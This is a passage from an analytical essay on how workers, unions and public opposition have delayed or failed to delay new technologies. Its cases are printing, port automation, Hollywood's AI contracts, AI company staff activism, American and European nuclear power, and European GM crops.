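Sherman (2012) says in *The Long Goodbye* that the strike helped to close four of the city's seven newspapers. Some were already weak, and television was taking their readers and advertisers. Meanwhile, newspapers elsewhere adopted the new typesetting, and non-union ones such as the Los Angeles Times did so quickly.

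When a dispute stopped work at the Daily News in 1974, managers found that the machines let them print two million copies a day without the printers. That July the printers' union accepted unlimited automation at the Daily News and The New York Times in return for lifetime jobs for its current members. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* puts the number of protected workers at 1,785. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press*.

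The Times first aimed to computerize its typesetting in 1964 and finished in July 1978. The union could have delayed the change by at most fourteen years, and the actual delay may have been shorter, because the early systems were less capable and the paper might have waited anyway. Among these cases, this is the clearest success at slowing a machine's adoption. But the union shrank, because the deal left it almost no way to bring in young printers.

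### Wapping, 1986

British printers fought computerized typesetting and eventually lost. In 1978 and 1979 they held out through a shutdown of almost a year at The Times of London and kept most of their control over typesetting. The paper's next owner, Rupert Murdoch, secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London. When the print unions struck in January 1986, he dismissed about 5,500 workers and moved his four national newspapers there. Members of the electricians' union ran the equipment, and trucks delivered the papers because rail workers might have refused to.

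Recent laws limited picketing and sympathy strikes, a court seized one print union's funds, and the police kept the road to the plant open. The printers had wanted to keep control of the work, but their unions gave up in February 1987 and accepted redundancy payments. Other national newspapers soon made similar changes.

### The East and Gulf Coast ports, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days. They suspended the strike after employers offered raises of 62 percent over six years, which would take top pay from $39 to $63 an hour, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). The two sides did not settle their dispute over automation until January 2025.

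The Maritime Executive's *ILA members ratify 6 year contract with accommodations for technology* reports that the International Longshoremen's Association had declared it would not accept automation or semi-automation at any port. The union won only half of that demand. The contract bars equipment "devoid of human interaction", but employers can keep adding cranes that work partly on their own. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that they must add one job for each such crane. These cranes still need fewer workers than conventional ones, because one person can supervise several by video. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its 116.

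Clerks have stronger protection. The master contract published by USMX, the employers' alliance, bars employers from using "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical work. If auditors find that a terminal has broken the contract's technology rules, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for local workers. The union may withhold labor if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation.

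Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). Employers argue that ports without spare land need modern cranes to handle more cargo. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) cites a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing them.

### What separated delay from defeat

Three conditions explain most of the difference: whether workers controlled a chokepoint, whether competitors could use the machine elsewhere, and which side the state took.

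| Case | Control of a chokepoint | Could others use the machine elsewhere? | The state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire croppers, 1812 | Weak | Yes | With the owners | Defeat |
| Swing rioters, 1830 | Weak | Yes, but farmers had limited reason to | Divided locally, harsh nationally | Probably delay |
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Strong | Hard to move the cargo | Little intervention | Machines in return for money |
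| New York printers, 1962–74 | Strong until 1974 | Yes, but not for New York's news | Mediated | Delay, then lifetime jobs |
| Wapping, 1986 | Lost when the new plant opened | Yes, at the owner's new plant | With the owner | Defeat |
| East Coast ports, 2024–25 | Strong | Hard to move the cargo | Did not stop the strike | Full automation barred until 2030 |

Sociologists use the term "structural power" for workers' ability to impose costs through their position in production, which machines can take away. New York's elevator operators severely disrupted the city when they struck at the end of the Second World War. Passengers then learned to press the buttons themselves, and Freeman reports that the number of operators fell by 55 percent between 1950 and 1970. Printers had the same power until managers could produce newspapers without them.

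Competition can weaken worker resistance because a firm that cannot use a machine may lose business to one that can. A Los Angeles newspaper with cheaper typesetting could not easily take a New York paper's readers, so New York's publishers could keep old methods for longer. Ports are even harder to replace. But cloth was easy to ship, so a mill owner who gave in to the croppers would have faced cheaper cloth from one who did not.

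The federal government's position can shift with politics. President Biden declined to use his legal power to seek a pause in the 2024 port strike. Donald Trump, then president-elect, said that December that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" it caused workers, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*. Trump has also fought state limits on AI, so his sympathy with dockworkers is weak evidence of how he views AI developers.

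Two economic historians have argued that workers and craftsmen blocked machines more often before industrialization than after. Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) argues that rulers often found it safer to block a machine, because they gained little from higher output and risked a revolt if craftsmen lost their living. In Britain this changed as merchants and manufacturers gained influence in Parliament and competition between states made it dangerous to fall behind. Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) and later work, puts more weight on institutions. Craft guilds could forbid methods that threatened their members. Once guilds weakened and buyers decided which methods survived, workers who lost out could only petition or turn to violence.

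Workers' earlier successes against machines may have been smaller than they appear. Authorities in the German lands banned the ribbon loom in 1685 and again in 1719, which suggests that weavers had kept using it. The historian S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that guilds also spread new techniques, through apprenticeship and traveling craftsmen, and mostly opposed machines that favored owners with a lot of capital. If he is right, workers lost less power with industrialization than Frey and Mokyr suggest, though their explanation of why the British state turned against machine-breakers could still hold.

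### How long the successes lasted

These delays lasted years or decades before the machines were adopted. Steam-powered threshing spread across England in the 1850s. The ban on full automation at East Coast ports expires on September 30, 2030, unless the union can renew it. In 1999, West Coast employers were still complaining about work practices and wanted a return to the "original intent" of the 1960 agreement, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Longshore settlement may bring 3 years of labor peace*. Later contracts allowed more automation, and some West Coast terminals now run cranes with no operator.

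Protections for people already in the job lasted longest. Freeman concludes that New York's unions served their members well but the next generation badly. On the city's docks, the union accepted smaller work gangs in 1964 in return for guaranteed pay for 1,600 hours a year. In 1989, about 8,000 men moved 50 percent more cargo than 35,000 had in 1954.

All of these workers fought over the use of machines that already existed. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, 44 years before the Swing riots. While New York's printers kept typesetting computers out, manufacturers sold them to newspapers in other cities and went on improving them. The only sign that resistance affected invention is the fall in patenting that Caprettini and Voth reported in 2017 but left out of their 2020 paper. AI developers can do without the business of a port that bars AI from clerical work, or of a film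 studio that agreed to limits on AI after the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The workers who could slow the building of frontier AI are the developers' own staff and the people who make chips and build data centers, and none of these disputes involved workers in a comparable position.

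## What unions, creative guilds and AI company staff can force today

In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver argues that workers' structural power comes from having scarce skills and from holding jobs that everyone else's work depends on. Film actors have both kinds of power, since a studio can't finish a half-shot film without its lead. They can therefore influence how studios use AI, but not how fast developers improve it.

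### What the strikes won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck the film and television studios in May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days, according to VentureBeat. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, joined in July and stayed out for 118 days. Both unions were also fighting the studios over pay, so only part of the strikes' cost was due to AI.

Under the writers' contract, AI can't write or rewrite scripts, and its output is not source material. A studio can still generate a draft, but Written By, the guild's magazine, explains that the draft doesn't count when the studio works out a writer's pay and credit. The studio therefore has to pay the person who reworks it much as if they had started from scratch, which removes a large part of the saving. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to. Good Morning America pointed out that the deal did not stop studios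 from training AI.

The actors won a rule requiring consent and pay for digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness. It covers dead performers as well as living ones, according to SAG-AFTRA's list of its gains.

Video game performers struck for longer than either group, for 320 days from July 2024 to June 2025 (Fuster 2025, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*). Their contract raised pay by 15.17 percent at once and by 3 percent in each of the next three Novembers, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. Performers can also suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Otherwise, a studio with usable replicas could keep working without them.

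### The 2026 film and television contracts

Writers, actors and directors agreed to four-year contracts in 2026 without striking. The actors' contract has the most detailed AI terms. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists them, and the table combines them with the writers' terms.

| What a studio may want to do | Rule | Effect |
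|---|---|---|
| Treat AI output as a script's source material | Not allowed since 2023 | Forbids |
| Make a writer use AI | Not allowed since 2023 | Forbids |
| Use an actor's replica during a strike | Not allowed where the actor could refuse the work and the use needs consent | Forbids |
| Use a replica that the actor already owns | At least the day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) | Prices |
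| Dub an actor into another language with a replica | Needs consent for films that start shooting from July 2027 | Permits, with consent |
| Cast a wholly synthetic performer | Notice to the union, bargaining and a test of added value | Permits, with conditions |
| License films or scripts to an outside AI developer | Notice to the union, and talks if it asks | Permits |

The synthetic performer clause is the most ambitious. Studios state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor's lost pay. RedShark News reports that union leaders expect this to confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. They may be right, but a statement of intent is weaker than a ban, and much will depend on how arbitrators interpret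 the vague phrase "significant additional value".

The licensing clause is the only one that covers an input to frontier AI, training data, and it is among the weakest. For actors, it applies when a studio sells an outside company the right to train a public, commercial AI system on their performances. It doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model or a developer that copies films without a license. Even where it applies, the union gets notice and a meeting, and the contract doesn't oblige the studio to pay performers anything. The WGA has a similar clause for scripts. Studios must also notify the Directors Guild of America when they license directors' work for AI training, according to the Miami Herald.

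The directors' contract restates that a person must do a director's work and gives directors control over AI-generated footage. It also sets up an AI training program that employers pay for, according to the DGA (2026). Like the dockworkers in 1960, the directors accepted the new technology and bargained over who would run it.

The unions accepted longer contracts in return for other gains. The writers' negotiators agreed to four years instead of the usual three to get more money for their health fund, WGA told its members, and the guild expects the fund to receive at least $321 million more over the contract. Actors got raises of 3 percent a year, compared with 7 percent in the first year of the contract they won by striking in 2023, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. More than 90 percent of voting writers and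 actors approved the deals, but only 19.3 percent of the actors voted, Screen Daily reports.

The writers' contract runs to May 2030 and the actors' to June 2030. If the compute used to train the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 625-fold in four years. The unions will probably have to apply rules written for the AI of 2026 to very different systems.

### How studios have used AI since

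Studios have adopted AI widely under these contracts. In 2025 Netflix said it had used AI to create a building collapse in *The Eternaut*, make actors look younger in *Happy Gilmore 2* and plan costumes and sets for *Billionaires' Bunker*, according to Outlook Business. The Next Web reported that 300 Netflix titles were using AI by the summer of 2026. Netflix also bought Ben Affleck's company InterPositive, whose tools repair lighting and generate missing shots. Slashdot reported the price as half a billion dollars.

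*La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza* (Bahamonde, 2026) reports a Los Angeles Times survey of 250 vacancies at the main studios in late June. Almost 30 of them, about 12 percent, involved AI. According to Slashdot's summary, Disney, Netflix and Amazon were hiring for creative work such as visual effects, animation and dubbing, while Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony wanted AI mainly for marketing and audience data.

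Most of these uses avoid the work that writers and actors protected. Visual effects artists and film crews are more exposed. Their union, IATSE, accepts AI as a tool as long as members don't lose jobs, but that position does not bind employers. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Duke University. AI is unlikely to be the main reason, since studios were already making fewer shows, but the loss leaves crews with less bargaining power.

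The contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. In July 2026 The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* reported that a computer-generated performer would star in a film. SAG-AFTRA responded that audiences were not interested in such work. If audiences do watch these films, producers who haven't signed could undercut the studios that have, and those studios would then press for looser terms in 2030.

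The guilds have changed who must consent to AI and who gets paid for it. There is little sign that they have slowed its use, though studios might have adopted it even faster without the contracts.

### Laws that unions have backed

Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so union contracts don't cover most of them. Unions therefore seek laws too. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, cites rules in New York and California that require advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, according to Diario Libre's *Hollywood exige frenar la clonación de actores con IA* (2026). His union also supports the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would protect people's voices and likenesses. Creative workers can also sue AI developers for copyright infringement.

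In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, sponsored by the state's labor federation, in October 2025. The ban gives workers some protection against software errors, but an employer may be able to comply by having a manager review the decision. It also still lets companies cut jobs that AI can do, which is what many union members fear most.

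Driverless vehicles have produced harder fights because the unions involved want to keep a person in the job. California's legislature passed two Teamsters-backed bills that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, New York Governor Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan a month later because legislators did not support it.

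New York's unions and taxi drivers only had to keep an existing law in place, while the Teamsters needed a new law and a governor's signature. A state can keep driverless vehicles off only its own roads, and Aurora Innovation started its commercial driverless truck service in Texas in 2025. Neither campaign limits the general-purpose models that frontier developers build.

### Why construction unions want data centers

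The workers who build data centers could delay frontier AI directly, but they benefit when more are built. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2024 that a typical data center employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens. Each construction job ends within a year or two, so electricians and pipefitters need a steady supply of new sites and would lose work almost immediately under a moratorium.

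Construction unions opposed Denver's moratorium and supported the federal permitting act. This puts them at odds with unions whose members face AI at work, such as National Nurses United, which backed the October walkout. A nurse who refuses to use an AI system can affect one hospital, and a nurses' strike wouldn't reduce any developer's compute. Electricians could delay a large training site for months, but their unions have no reason to want that.

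Construction unions may still oppose a particular project, for example if the developer hires non-union contractors. Business groups in California have long accused them of using environmental reviews to force agreements on union labor. If unions do the same with data centers, a developer can end the delay by hiring their members.

Chip workers have an even stronger position, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. The largest maker, TSMC in Taiwan, has no union. Workers at Samsung, which makes memory chips, held the first strike in the company's history in July 2024, over pay and bonuses. Samsung reported no disruption to production, and the strikers returned within about a month without a deal. They wanted a larger share of the company's income, so they had no interest in cutting output for its own sake.

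### What staff at AI companies have tried

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

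The letter is weak evidence of conflict between staff and employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and OpenAI issued a supportive statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers asked for the means to slow down later, but they didn't ask their companies to slow down now or threaten to stop working. The letter may matter more in Washington, where legislators who want limits can now cite the people who build the systems.

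Staff put more direct pressure on Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to election records cited by Gizmodo, he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that later spent heavily against Alex Bores. After what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from employees, Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. OpenAI says its staff donate in a personal capacity and that the company has given nothing to any super PAC.

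*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees also gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favors stricter rules. The donation that Brockman abandoned was more than 100 times as large, so objections at work evidently changed the balance of campaign money more than the employees' donations did. But Brockman's decision took nothing away from OpenAI's research, and it doesn't show that staff could win a demand that would take something away from it.

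Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not allow its AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over the work Anthropic had refused. Google's staff had persuaded the company to leave a Pentagon project in 2018, but by 2026 a company that refused such work could expect to lose it to a rival.

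### Whether researchers have more power than guilds

AI researchers are scarcer than screenwriters, and companies pay them accordingly. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But the employees were acting to restore the existing leadership, and a pending stock sale would have made many of them rich.

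Researchers who own stock in their company have a reason to protect the pace of development, because their shares lose value if the company falls behind. But a researcher who has already sold shares can afford to resign, and a public resignation can draw attention, as Jacob Coxon's did when he left Anthropic. Losing one researcher harms a company much less than losing most of its staff.

Fast hiring and rival employers also weaken a walkout. With staff growing two- to threefold a year, a company that lost a third of its people would fall four to seven months behind in headcount. The loss could be more serious if the best researchers left, but many of them would join competitors or start their own companies. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati left to found Thinking Machines. Employees of both new companies signed the July letter. A walkout may therefore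 slow one company much more than the field as a whole.

Staff who want a slower pace therefore need several companies to act together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that this is difficult because each developer may prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Film unions solve this problem by signing one contract with all the major studios. AI researchers have no such union, and the signers of the July letter appealed to the government instead.

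AI may further weaken the position of AI company staff. New York's printers lost their veto once managers could print without them, and an AI developer could likewise keep working through a strike if its systems did most of its research. For a time, AI may instead strengthen the staff's position, because a researcher who directs many AI agents is harder to replace than one who works alone. That advantage would last only as long as the agents needed direction.

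## What public opposition did to nuclear power

Economic pressures could have ended the American nuclear boom without any protest, though nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that the public stopped. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and none after 1978. In those years protesters occupied building sites and lawyers challenged licenses, but demand for electricity also slowed, interest rates rose and construction costs climbed.

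### When American utilities stopped ordering reactors

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts 259 reactors that utilities and federal agencies ordered from 1953 onward. They later cancelled 124 of them.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 1971 (Calvert Cliffs ruling, July) | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
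| 1973 (oil embargo, October) | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 (Three Mile Island, March) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came too late to explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors. By then orders had been close to zero for four years, and 53 of the 124 cancellations (43 percent) had already happened. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey 2013) gives a similar figure, 40 percent. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

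Koomey and Hultman put more weight on economics in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year since around 1960, so supply had to double every ten years. After the oil shocks, growth fell to about 3 percent, and doubling would take more than 23 years. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the yearly peak, but they had 35 percent more in 1975 and stayed at 30 percent or above until at least 1984. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which hurt anyone borrowing for a project that took a decade to build.

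Even so, most of the cancellations came after the accident, including 48 from 1979 to 1982. Utilities still finished many of the plants they had started, and the number of operable reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, so Poberejsky and Gex (2024) overstate the accident's effect when they argue that it halted the growth of the US reactor fleet. The accident may still have prevented orders from recovering later, but utilities with so much spare capacity had little reason to order new plants in the early 1980s.

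Hultman and Koomey's timing argument deals with the accident. It says less about the protesters, who had been contesting reactors for years before 1979.

### Calvert Cliffs and the fights over single plants

Opponents won their most important court case in July 1971. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh environmental harm before approving a project. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, had told its hearing boards to ignore the subject unless somebody raised it. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit wrote that the commission's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act" and ordered it to weigh environmental costs for every reactor, even where nobody objected.

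The ruling gave opponents more chances to delay plants but no veto. Courts could overturn a license if the commission had skipped a step, but probably could not do so just because they disagreed with its judgment. Resources, an environmental policy magazine, reported in 1971 that the decision affected 97 reactors and that the commission was letting most construction continue. The following April, the same court rejected as premature a request to halt work on one plant while the commission reviewed it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972).

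*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, claims that licensing stopped for two years after the ruling. It also claims that reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25 percent more. Government figures show that construction permits slowed, but the commission still issued eight in 1972. Utilities also ordered 80 reactors in the two years after the ruling, which suggests they did not think it had ruined the business. The 25 percent figure compares costs before and after the ruling, so some of the increase may be due to new rules on cooling systems that arrived in the same period.

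Opponents then fought plant by plant. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how activists at Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire taught themselves reactor engineering and regulatory law to contest each plant's faults. Police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook in 1977. Seabrook's first reactor received a full-power license in 1990, fourteen years after its construction permit and two years after its main owner went bankrupt. The second reactor was never finished.

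Local government stopped the Shoreham plant on Long Island after it was built. Federal rules adopted after the Three Mile Island accident required an evacuation plan, which gave organized neighbors a new way to block a plant. In 1983 Suffolk County declared that it could not safely evacuate the area and refused to take part in the planning, and New York State backed the county. The plant received its full-power license in April 1989 and closed two months later without ever selling power commercially.

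### How opposition raised costs

Delay is expensive because a utility pays interest on money it has already spent while the plant earns nothing. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion evenly over the construction period and pays 10 percent interest. If construction takes five years, interest adds about $280 million by the time the plant opens. If it takes twelve years, interest adds about $870 million, and the plant costs 46 percent more in total even though the concrete, steel and wages cost the same. US plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types took 150 to 200 months, or more than 12 years, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*.

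Rule changes during construction did further damage because builders had to redo finished work. Koomey points out that the industry made this worse by starting some reactors with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. Those reactors would have needed expensive changes under any rules.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) used government cost records for one common Westinghouse design and found that 72 percent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings. According to the records, the causes included new safety rules and constant redesign, but also poor planning and low morale among workers.

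They also studied why the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the rise to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, and roughly 40 percent to productivity losses that no regulation directly required. In one survey, workers could do nothing useful for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, largely because they lacked tools, materials or space.

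The 30 percent is a poor measure of what protesters achieved. The direct cost of the containment was only 3 to 4 percent of total plant costs in 1976 and 1987, and most of its increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse redesigned the building. Safety rules also had causes other than protest. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new fire standards that regulators would probably have written even without protests.

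### The dispute over the cost data

Researchers dispute how much costs rose and when. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected cost figures for 349 reactors in seven countries. US reactors under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and a median construction time 2.2 times as long. Costs rose much less in most other countries and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nothing inherent in nuclear technology makes it more expensive over time. If they are right, regulation and politics would account for more of the rise in American costs.

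Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the figures are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. They also said that the French figures omit billions of euros and that the South Korean ones come from the country's own utility and were not independently audited. They argued that costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s. The original team replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that the critics had confused trends in actual costs with overruns against estimates. The critics had also complained that nobody could check the data, which the Breakthrough Institute has since published.

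Overnight costs are useful for comparing designs, but they exclude interest, so they are the wrong measure of the effect of opposition, much of which came through delay. Including interest would make the American increase after 1979 look even larger. But costs were already rising steeply before the Three Mile Island accident that year. The Cato Institute reports that they rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors that builders started from 1967 on and finished before the accident.

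The new rules did not slow every plant equally. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that St. Lucie 2 in Florida, under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, took only six years to build. Its builders faced the same federal rules as those at Seabrook, so management and local politics must explain part of the difference.

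The American evidence suggests that slower demand ended the ordering boom. Opposition mattered more for plants already under construction, helping to delay them and raise their costs, and it could be decisive at a particular site.

### Votes in Austria, Sweden and California

Austria is a cleaner test of the effect of public opposition, because its only nuclear power plant was already finished. The government held a referendum on whether to switch on the plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube near Vienna. On November 5, 1978, 50.5 percent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant has never run. Construction costs cannot explain the decision, since Austria had already paid them, and neither can the Three Mile Island accident, which happened almost five months after the vote.

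The vote was still not purely about nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed in office and won an election the following year. Austria also had plenty of hydropower and could do without one reactor. It later built a coal plant near Zwentendorf that used the transmission lines meant for the reactor.

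Sweden's referendum in March 1980 changed much less. It capped the nuclear program for three decades but removed little of what had already been built. All three options promised an end to nuclear power, but two of them, which together won 58 percent of the vote, allowed the country to finish and run the reactors it had begun. The third, which would have closed the existing plants within ten years, received 38.7 percent. Sweden had six reactors in operation at the time and twelve by 1985. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last of them, then abandoned it. The government forced two to close, in 1999 and 2005, and owners shut four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly because they were losing money, which left six running.

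In 1976, seven American states voted on proposals to restrict nuclear power, and voters rejected all of them. California's measure lost by two to one. Trying to avoid that vote, the state's legislature had passed a milder law that bars new reactors until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state's motive was economic. The United States still has no permanent disposal site, so the law has given opponents much of what they wanted by keeping new reactors out of the country's most populous state for half a century.

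### Why France kept building

France began building about 50 reactors between 1974 and 1984, and by 1990 they supplied roughly three-quarters of its electricity. It did this despite protests. In 1977, tens of thousands of people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville, and one protester died in clashes with the police.

French opponents were numerous but had few ways to delay reactors, as Kitschelt's comparison of political systems would predict. The prime minister, Pierre Messmer, launched the program in 1974 without a vote in parliament. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered all the reactors, and one company supplied them in a few standard series. Public inquiries came after the government had made the main decision, and the courts rarely intervened. The state backed the utility's borrowing, so delays did not threaten it with bankruptcy as they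 did the owners of Seabrook. France also had little domestic oil or gas, and the Communist Party and the largest union federation both supported nuclear power.

Opponents did better when they had allies in office. François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany after winning the presidency in 1981, and a government that included the Greens closed the Creys-Malville reactor in the late 1990s. Neither decision changed the size of France's nuclear program much.

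Reactor costs also rose in France, where opponents had little influence on construction. The Breakthrough Institute acknowledges that each new class of French reactor cost more than the last, and Koomey and colleagues think the increase was larger than official figures indicate. They put the total cost of building the fleet at €106 billion, including interest, compared with the €73 billion that Lovering's team used. Some of the rise therefore came from the technology and from stricter safety standards everywhere. Costs rose far more in the United States, and domestic opposition is one of several possible reasons for the difference.

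### The revival, and what it cannot quickly restore

The halt in new American construction lasted more than 30 years. In 2013 work began on four reactors, two in South Carolina and two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners in South Carolina abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Vogtle's reactors opened in 2023 and 2024. Cato puts their cost at more than $11,000 per kilowatt, over double the original projections, and blames weak construction management, unreliable suppliers and unfinished designs. The long pause probably contributed, because few American workers or suppliers had built a reactor before.

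AI companies have since become some of the nuclear industry's most eager customers. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which would allow its owner to reopen it. That reactor had restarted in 1985 and closed in 2019, when cheap natural gas was undercutting nuclear plants, according to Physics Today. Google signed a similar deal in October 2025 for the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035 from existing plants and new designs.

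Politicians have moved in the same direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a faster licensing process and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. No large reactor was under construction at the end of 2025. Very few closed plants are intact enough to reopen, and new ones take years to build even with a willing buyer. In 2003 the Energy Information Administration listed construction of Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee as stopped indefinitely. The reactor opened in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

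Support for nuclear power has recovered unevenly. Gallup's polling still shows a majority of Americans against a nuclear plant in their area, so new reactors could meet some of the same local resistance as the data centers they would supply. In Europe, Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Sweden lifted its ban on replacement reactors in 2010, by 174 votes to 172, and now offers state loans for new ones. But Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, and Austria wrote its ban on nuclear power into the constitution in 1999.

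## How Europe turned against genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops kept nearly all of them out of European fields, even though there had been no accident like Chernobyl. GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. In 1996 the European Union (EU) approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had made resistant to its weedkiller Roundup. By 1999 the EU had stopped approving new GM crops, and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food.

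| Year | Event | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | GM soy reaches Europe | Protests at ports, which could not stop legal cargo |
| 1998–1999 | Supermarkets drop GM ingredients | Retailers' control over own-brand food |
| 1998–2004 | EU approves no new GM crops | National governments' votes and objections |
| 2004 | EU extends compulsory labels | Shoppers' ability to see and refuse GM food |
| 2006 | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules against the EU | Exporting countries' use of trade law |
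| 2015 | EU lets member states refuse cultivation | National bans that need no proof of risk |
| 2026 | EU loosens rules for some gene-edited plants | EU legislation, which opponents are challenging in court |

### Soybeans that shoppers could not avoid

In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. GM soybeans arrived that autumn. American exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans because separating them would have been difficult and expensive, according to The Independent's *Focus*. Hundreds of processed foods contain soy, and shoppers could not tell from the labels which ones contained the new beans. Greenpeace tried to stop a ship from unloading at Liverpool, The Independent reported, but the cargo was legal.

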